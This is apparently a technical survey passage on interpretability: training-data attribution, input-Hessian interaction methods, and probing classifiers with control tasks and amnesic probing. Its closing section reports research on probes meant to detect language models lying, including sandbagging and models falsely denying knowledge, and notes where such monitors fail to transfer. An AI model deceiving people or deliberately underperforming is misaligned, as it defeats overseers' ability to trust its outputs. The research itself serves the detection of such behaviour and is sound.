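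Representer points avoid the Hessian by looking only at the last layer. Suppose its weights $w$ turn a vector of features $f_i$ into an output for training example $i$, and training includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for $w$ gives a prediction of

$$w^\top f = \sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_i\, f_i^\top f, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{L_i'}{\mu N},$$

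where $L_i'$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output. The prediction is thus an exact sum of contributions from the training examples. But the formula holds only at a minimum of the penalised loss, so one usually has to refit the last layer first, and the explanation then describes the refitted model. It also takes the features as given, so it can't credit an example for shaping the earlier layers.

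Unlike TracIn and gradient similarity, unrolled differentiation accounts for how later training changes the effect of an earlier step. SOURCE approximates this calculation to avoid following every step. MAGIC follows every step by saving a checkpoint at each one and tracing backwards from the query's loss to the training examples.

With the Adam optimiser, a checkpoint for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 48 GB at two bytes per number, because Adam keeps two extra numbers per parameter. That is manageable for a short fine-tuning run, but saving a checkpoint at each of 100,000 pretraining steps would take 4.8 petabytes. Each new query also needs another trace. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which examines how advocacy on Wikipedia affects language models' values, used MAGIC in a fine-tuning experiment with two sets of queries. Pilot work had suggested that results from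 one random ordering of the data could be noisy, so the study used five orderings for each query set, for ten runs in total.

### Removing a grammatical pattern and retraining

Early tests checked whether influence functions could find mislabelled images or predict the effect of removing a few examples. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked sentences contain the property that the model's answer depends on, which is closer to how people use influence functions on language models.

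One test used GPT-2 models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens and a second set trained on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular property. It included only questions that the model trained on the full text answered correctly and the other got wrong. The first model probably learned those answers from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

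Four of the properties were grammatical. One was the use of quantifiers after *there*, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". The others were reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), words such as *anymore* that usually need a negation, and the order of words in questions such as "Which girls ran?". Each question was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the property. The results for the largest model were:

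| Property | Accuracy with full and filtered data | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after *there* | 98%, 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Words such as *anymore* | 86%, 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Word order in questions | 59%, 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75%, 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC was the most consistent method. These figures come from one training run per model, and the second row covers only 33 questions, so small differences between methods don't mean much.

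Sindlinger and colleagues also tested BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It scored 100% on reflexives, roughly matched K-FAC on word order, and did worse than the best influence method on the other two grammatical properties.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the BM25 method and the answer key used nearly the same rule. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in a word such as *himself* or *herself*, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to little more than searching for that word. The researchers had also identified reflexive sentences by searching for those words.

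For facts, such as a person's birthplace, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the person and the place. With a model trained on Wikipedia, the best result was 26%. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC here. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so these facts were hard to isolate. Results on larger models have also been modest. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which EK-FAC placed documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

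Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related to the query. For reflexives, they included examples like "the boy hurt his knee", in which the pronoun matches its subject. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives more weight to a single name in a short text.

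The test was also somewhat easier than real use because it subtracted the influence on an incorrect sentence. Someone has to know the right answer and write a wrong one that differs only in the relevant way. K-FAC did much worse on reflexives and words such as *anymore* when it had only the correct sentence.

### Retraining without indirect evidence

A sentence that looks related to a query may not have taught the model anything. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by removing such sentences and retraining. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and called the 60,000 most influential of the rest *indirect evidence*.

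For every pattern in all five models, retraining without this indirect evidence lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 best BM25 matches lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence. The effects were also fairly specific, since removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

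This is strong evidence that EK-FAC can find groups of sentences that matter, including ones a person might not think to look for, but it doesn't show that the score for any single sentence is accurate. The damage was also greatest for patterns the models had barely learned, where losing a small amount of useful text might easily change the answers.

"Indirect" has a narrow meaning here. One pattern was reflexives in sentences with a relative clause, such as "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" counted as indirect evidence because it has no relative clause, but Sindlinger and colleagues would have counted it as a direct example of a reflexive. Some of the sentences that mattered most to Dai's models may be ones that a simpler definition would have counted as direct evidence.

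For five common patterns, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 direct examples. This did less damage than removing the indirect evidence, probably because many other direct examples remained. The whole experiment required training 270 models and used about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though each model had only 67 million parameters.

### Curvature, gradient similarity and keyword search

Including curvature usually improves on gradient similarity, but how much depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 test, gradient similarity had an LDS of 0.06, while LoGRA reached 0.31 with the same amount of stored data. LDS measures how well the scores predict the effect of training on a random subset of the data, which requires reasonable scores for all the examples in it, including the many with little influence.

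The gap was smaller when the test used only the top-ranked examples. Li and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B for one more step on these examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the query's text. The score was 0.41% for gradient similarity and 0.55% for LoGRA. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, TrackStar did much worse than gradient similarity on word order in questions, so adding a rough estimate of curvature doesn't always help.

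The choice of loss can matter more than curvature. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. For TRAK, another projection method, it fell from about 90% to below 10%. TracIn, SOURCE and the other gradient methods stayed below 35% throughout.

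Part of the problem is that the usual training loss gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore gets only 1% of the weight it would have if the loss were the negative log-odds. The tokens that state a memorised fact can contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient, while less predictable words elsewhere in the document still contribute.

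Yu and colleagues switched to the second loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the harder settings, with 50 documents per fact and many irrelevant documents that resembled the queries, this raised gradient similarity's success rate from 1% to 100% without using curvature. Facts tied to a few invented words are an ideal case for the change, and real knowledge is probably spread more widely. But the new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where removing the top-ranked examples and retraining had up to 4.9 times as much effect as before.

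BM25 did well on the invented facts from the start, because the function names were distinctive and appeared in both the queries and the right documents. Keyword search such as BM25 is a sensible first choice for finding documents that state a fact in recognisable words. It needs no gradients, checkpoints or other access to the model.

BM25 can't show what a model learned from the documents it ranks, because it would give the same ranking for any model. It also ignores word order, which seems to matter a good deal. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that training text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. The text that affects a model most may also share few words with the query. Dai and colleagues found that removing the text EK-FAC ranked highest did more damage than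 removing the text BM25 ranked highest.

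## Second derivatives with respect to the input

Differentiating a model's output $f$ twice with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed, gives a Hessian matrix with entries $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. Each entry shows how the effect of changing feature $i$ depends on feature $j$. The Hessian in an influence function instead describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. The input Hessian needs no training data, and it has one row per input feature instead of one per parameter.

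Second derivatives with respect to the input can show how the effect of one word depends on another, which a list with one score per word can't. In the review "this movie was not bad", for example, the effect of *bad* depends on the *not* before it.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

The main method for finding such interactions builds on Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A user first chooses a *baseline* $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings set to zero. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

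$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Averaging the gradient along a path to the input solves the problem of flat stretches, where the plain gradient is zero. For a function that rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and then stays flat, the gradient on the path from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole change in the output.

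The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is called *completeness*. A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path, and comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$ shows whether it has used enough points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to get the sum within 5% of that difference.

The straight path used by Integrated Gradients is also a choice. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which answer is better. They also acknowledge that Integrated Gradients doesn't address interactions.

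### Applying the method to its own output

An attribution $\phi_i(x)$ is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much each feature contributed to it. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) do this in *Explaining Explanations*, and call the result Integrated Hessians. For two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

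The diagonal entries $\Gamma_{ii}$ have the same form plus a term with the first derivative. Completeness carries over, with each row summing to that feature's attribution and the whole matrix summing to $f(x) - f(x')$.

For $f = x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ along the path is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, so $\phi_1 = 2 \times 1.5 = 3$. Similarly, $\phi_2 = 3 \times 1 = 3$. For any input, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ both equal $x_1x_2/2$, which is half of $f$, so the second application also splits each of them equally. All four entries of the matrix are therefore 1.5, and they add up to 6, the value of $f$.

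The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), the same function at the same input has an interaction of 0.5 instead of 1.5. If no single baseline seems natural, one can average over many baselines drawn from the training set, much as SHAP does with its background sample. In a test on artificial data, Janizek and colleagues found that averaging detected interactions better than a single baseline, but it also makes the method depend on a dataset.

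Integrating along a path can detect interactions that the Hessian at the input misses. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the XOR function, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are on, the output is as low as at the baseline, and Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both inputs. The Hessian at that point is also zero, because the network is flat there. Integrated Hessians gives 5.48 for each input by itself and −5.48 for each off-diagonal entry, correctly showing that the interaction between the inputs cancels their positive individual effects.

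The method helped explain why two classifiers disagreed about "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT rated the review positive and had a positive interaction between *not* and *bad*. A simpler network rated it negative, and most of its interactions were negative.

Other interactions are harder to interpret. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the adjectives interact negatively with *movie* but positively with one another. DistilBERT already classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.8% confidence, so the extra adjectives barely changed the output, and the same total had to be divided among more words. The positive interaction between *terrible* and *awful* therefore means that the second word added little to the first, not that the model treated the pair as positive.

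### Why a pure product has diagonal terms

Janizek and colleagues describe $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect of feature $i$ after subtracting its interactions. This is misleading in the product example, where changing $x_1$ alone from a zero baseline leaves the output at zero, yet $\Gamma_{11}$ is 1.5.

The second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1^2$ is zero, so this 1.5 comes entirely from the first-derivative term. It measures how much of the credit given to $x_1$ depends on the value of $x_1$. That share is half, since the credit is $x_1x_2/2$.

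Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, argue that a function such as $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction, so a method should assign all of it to the pair. The Shapley–Taylor index does so, giving 6 to the pair and nothing to either feature alone. They also propose an augmented version of Integrated Hessians to address the problem. With the original version, it is safest to read the off-diagonal entries as interactions and not to read a diagonal entry as the effect a feature would have alone.

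### Networks with a zero Hessian

Many networks use the activation function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which makes their output piecewise linear. The second derivatives are then zero almost everywhere, so a program that computes them finds no interactions.

For example, $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 at (1, 1) but 0 if either input is 0, so the inputs interact. All the curvature lies on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and the program's sample points almost never fall on it. The program would therefore compute an interaction of zero, and the entries of the matrix would add up to about 0.31 instead of 1.

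Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation called *softplus*,

$$s_\beta(x) = \frac1\beta\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta x}\bigr),$$

which gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ increases. The network needs no retraining, but the explanation now describes a slightly altered model. (DistilBERT already uses a smooth activation function, so the film-review results didn't need this step.)

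They cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that the replacement barely changes a network's output or its first-order attributions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise show that Integrated Gradients on ReLU networks agrees with its results on softplus approximations. Neither result says that interactions stay the same, and in the small example they don't:

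| Activation | Change in output from the baseline | Attribution to each input | Interaction $\Gamma_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

As $\beta$ increases further, the interaction settles at about 0.17, so a large $\beta$ gives a more faithful answer. But a large $\beta$ also concentrates the curvature in a narrow band, which takes more sample points to measure. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of points needed that grows with $\beta^2$.

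They then tested deeper networks, with five and ten hidden layers, random weights and 100 random input features. For $\beta$ between 1 and 20, they measured the difference between the sum of the interactions and the change in output. Smoother networks needed fewer points, so smoothing makes the calculation easier, but this doesn't show that the smoothed network has the same interactions as the original.

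A better test used a ReLU network that had learned an artificial function with 20 known interactions among ten features. Integrated Hessians identified the largest interactions more accurately than the Hessian at the input and several other quick methods, and about as well as the Shapley-based indices. The smoothing evidently preserved the ranking, although this was an easy case because the network was small and fit the known function almost perfectly.

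Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, object that softplus smooths every neuron separately, which makes the combined effect on the output hard to control. They smooth the output instead, by averaging it over inputs with Gaussian noise $\delta$ added. They prove that the Hessian of this average is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta\,\nabla f(x + \delta)^\top\bigr],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. The formula contains only first derivatives. It measures whether noise that raises one feature also tends to raise the gradient for another, which is what an interaction means. As with influence functions on language models, a method that seems to require second derivatives can do without computing any.

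Torop and colleagues compared softplus smoothing with their own method by using each one's gradient and Hessian to predict a network's output near a given image. Their method had the lower error in all 18 settings, even though they tried over 100 values of $\beta$ for softplus and only three noise levels for their own. The gap was modest on handwritten digits, but on small colour photographs softplus often had about twice the error or more. The test concerns Hessians around a single point, so it doesn't show how much the choice of smoothing would change Integrated Hessians.

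### The number of pairs

With $d$ features there are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, and each needs its own integral along the path. Ten words make 45 pairs, and 500 words make 124,750. The model receives each word as an embedding, so the actual input is larger. With 768-number embeddings, as in DistilBERT, a ten-token review has 7,680 inputs and a Hessian with 59 million entries.

A program can avoid building the full Hessian matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by one word's difference from the baseline gives that word's interactions with all the others, so each point on the path needs one product per word. The double integral needs only a single series of points, because the formula depends only on the product $\alpha\beta$. Janizek and colleagues used 256 points for film reviews, which makes 2,560 products for ten words, each taking about as long as a gradient. With the same number of points, Integrated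 Gradients would need 256 gradients, while the plain gradient method would need one.

Second-derivative methods are harder to apply to images because the Hessian is so large. Torop and colleagues estimate that it has about $10^{10}$ entries for a typical ImageNet photograph, and their method has to store all of them. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) computes only selected rows of the Hessian, uses them to find groups of pixels that interact, and then scores each group with first derivatives. It still took 16 to 46 seconds per image, against less than 0.3 seconds for Integrated Gradients. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that softplus produced noisy interactions and chose a different smooth function. By default, their method also needs an extra model, which segments the image so that each group stays within one region.

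### Interactions from masked inputs

Interactions don't require derivatives at all. For two features, one can run the model with both present, with each one alone and with neither, and compute

$$f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, x_2') - f(x_1', x_2) + f(x_1', x_2').$$

This gives 6 for the product and 1 for the ReLU example, without smoothing. If there are other features, the result also depends on which of them are present. Shapley interaction indices average over every combination of the other features, as Shapley values do for single features, so the number of model runs doubles with each added feature. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a sampled version would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 predictions with 500 features.

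Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extend the approach from about 20 features to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They write the model's output on a masked text as

$$f(m) = \sum_{S} (-1)^{\sum_{i\in S} m_i}\,F(S),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and $S$ runs over all sets of words. A large $F(S)$ means that the words in $S$ matter together. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the words in each important set without a search through every set. With the settings in the paper, a text of 1,000 words takes roughly 38,000 model runs.

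In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to both *never* and *fails*. SPEX identifies the pair, but its formula can still give single features a share of a pure interaction. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), the coefficients for $x_1$, $x_2$ and the pair all have size 1.5, because removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 on average (6 if $x_2$ is present and 0 if it isn't).

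Kang and colleagues tested whether the recovered interactions predicted a model's output on new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score features separately. This is good evidence that the model uses these interactions on masked text, but masking leaves unnatural sentences, as LIME's deletions do. Integrated Hessians has a similar weakness because its path blends a review's embeddings with zeros, and these blends match no actual text.

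*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs by a factor of ten. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions from the trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also uses a proxy to estimate interactions. Both methods replace second derivatives with an extra model and its assumptions. ProxySPEX relies on the observation that when several words interact in a language model, smaller groups of the same words usually matter too. XOR is an exception because each input raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half, so neither has an average effect for a tree to find first.

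## Labelled datasets and probing classifiers

A *probe* tests whether a model represents a general property, such as grammar or dishonesty, that the researcher chooses in advance. Interaction scores don't show this, because they describe how particular words combine. The probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the target model's activations. It needs labelled examples, which is why Madsen and colleagues' grid marks it as requiring a dataset. Because the probe is itself a trained model, it can learn things from the labels that the target model doesn't represent.

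For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe is a logistic regression,

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is an activation. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the labels and leaves the target model unchanged. For a property with several classes, a matrix $A$ with one row per class replaces $w$, and the prediction becomes $\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$. The same classifier can take SAE features as input, and its weights can also serve as a concept activation vector.

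### Parse trees as distances

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", *chef* is one link from *was*, while *store* is four links away even though it stands next to it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix $B$ that turns these tree distances into distances between activations. They train it on sentences with known trees by minimising

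$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Bigl|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \,\Bigr|,$$

where $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$ and $d_T$ counts the links between two words.

Squared distances suit trees because each link can have a direction perpendicular to all the others. If $B$ sends *was* to (0, 0), *chef* to (1, 0) and *went* to (1, 1), the squared distances are 1 from *was* to *chef*, 1 from *chef* to *went* and 2 from *was* to *went*, as in the tree.

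Hewitt and Manning recover a tree by connecting the words with the shortest possible set of links. This got 82.5% of the links right with activations from BERT-large and 77.0% with ELMo, an earlier language model. Linking each word to the next got 48.9%. The best baseline, which passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network, got 59.8%, so the probe can recover more than half the links without any learned grammar in the activations. A matrix $B$ with 64 to 128 rows was enough for the best results. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a neural network would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test a strict claim about how the activations are arranged.

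### Control tasks

Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses parts of speech, but that requires three further claims:

- The accuracy comes from the activations and not from what the probe learned by itself.
- The probe reads the part of speech, not something that merely accompanies it in the dataset.
- The rest of the model relies on what the probe reads.

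*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanies Hewitt and Manning's paper, acknowledges that a probe answers only the "proxy question" of whether the model encodes the property in a form that this probe can extract.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check how much a probe can learn by itself. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence, and train the probe to predict these tags. It can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. With activations from ELMo's first layer, the results were:

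| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improves accuracy on real tags but makes the probe much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was 0.6 percentage points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because it makes words easier to identify.

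Low selectivity means a probe could have memorised the answers, but doesn't prove that it did. The control also has to test for the shortcut the probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main comparison outperformed this control.

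*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the use of random tags to test probes. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested otherwise. The activations identify the word, so success on random tags may also reflect information the activations contain.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe reading a property from activations and learning it. They define probing as estimating the information that activations $R$ carry about a property $T$, which is $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's prediction error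 can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about the model.

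Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For English parts of speech, BERT reduced the initial uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, which suggests that the part of speech of most words is obvious without context. For grammatical relations, which depend more on context, BERT's advantage was at most 12% of the initial uncertainty.

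The argument about information is correct, but information that is present may still be hard to use. An encrypted sentence carries as much information as the original, but neither a simple probe nor the next layer of a network could extract its grammar. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammar easier to extract, and they recommend that researchers define and measure this ease of extraction.

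Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such measure. Imagine sending the labels to someone who has only the activations. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. The total length in bits is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j \in \text{batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

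where $K$ is the number of classes, $n_1$ is the size of the first of $B$ batches, and $q_b(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on the batches before $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$. If a probe can learn the property from a few labels, the rest take little space.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers correctly predicted 97.5% of real tags and 91.9% of random ones. Although these accuracies are close, the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. With ELMo's context-free word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet the real tags had the shorter code. Code length was stable across ten probe designs, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the design.

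Other replies try to reconcile the two sides. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats a probe's accuracy and simplicity as competing goals and recommends considering both. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to randomising the representations. None of these measures tests whether the model uses the probed property.

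### Removing a property

A model can represent a property that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe could still tell past from present with 81.0% accuracy in one network, compared with 81.1% when the same kind of network was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a separate comparison, starting the same kind of network from random embeddings lowered the probe's accuracy from 78% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

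A more direct test is to remove the property and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT's final activations. They train a linear probe with weights $w$, erase the direction it uses,

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. If the property has several classes, each round erases one direction per class. They then measure how well BERT predicts words, and compare this with erasing the same number of random directions. BERT's original accuracy was about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

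| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
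| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe detected phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information didn't hurt BERT's performance. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't imply that the model uses the property at the probed layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used the phrase boundaries, so the result doesn't show that BERT never uses them.

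The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and erasing any 738 directions ruins word prediction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the chosen ones for two of the three properties tested.

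They also tried two gentler methods, which need only one direction per class. *Mean projection* erases the difference between each class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE uses a more elaborate calculation that provably removes everything a linear probe could read. In each cell below, the first figure is word prediction after erasing the property, and the second is after erasing random directions:

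| Property | Repeated erasure | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7%, 4.7% | 79.5%, 94.0% | 86.8%, 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6%, 4.9% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0%, 90.2% | 86.9%, 94.1% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

With either method, erasing the property now always does more harm than erasing random directions. This supports the original conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations and parts of speech, but the effects are far smaller than in the first experiment.

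Even a method that makes only small changes may remove other features correlated with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour the right one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes checking that an intervention completely changes the target property and leaves other properties unchanged, but it measures both with further probes, which need their own labels and assumptions.

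### Test sentences instead of activations

*Behavioural probes* don't need an extra classifier. Researchers write sentences that isolate one pattern and run the target model on them. Madsen and colleagues describe HANS, a dataset by McCoy and colleagues for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. HANS tests whether a model relies on shortcuts such as shared words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" shares its main words with "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT was 83% accurate on an ordinary test set but 17% accurate on HANS sentences of this kind.

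Faithfulness is less of a concern here because the results come directly from the model's output, but it is hard to know why the model gave that output. A model that never says one sentence follows from another would score 100% on sentences like the one above without understanding any of them, so a fair test also needs similarly worded sentences where the conclusion does follow. Similarly, a model can pass a test of verb agreement by matching the verb to the first noun if the first noun is always the subject. Ravichander and colleagues note that such tests are expensive to build and that isolating a single phenomenon is hard.

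### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

The same problem affects probes on current language models, most seriously those meant to detect lying. Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Rift* (2026) trained probes on true and false answers about 12 facts from one subject, such as geography, and tested them on other subjects. The probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on every transfer. But the lies followed a common template, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned to detect the template instead of deception.

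Transfer is much worse when the situations differ more. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. It scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.61 on *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on each of these datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information, but the role-playing probe had learned the wrong direction.

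Yoo and Skapars nearly closed the gap by restricting the probe to 8 to 15 directions, but choosing them required labels from the new dataset. They then had a language model describe each direction and choose those it judged most likely to generalise, which needs no new labels. This raised the score on the harder insider-trading dataset from 0.71 to 0.88, but on sandbagging only from 0.61 to 0.66.

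*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called Liars' Bench, which counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

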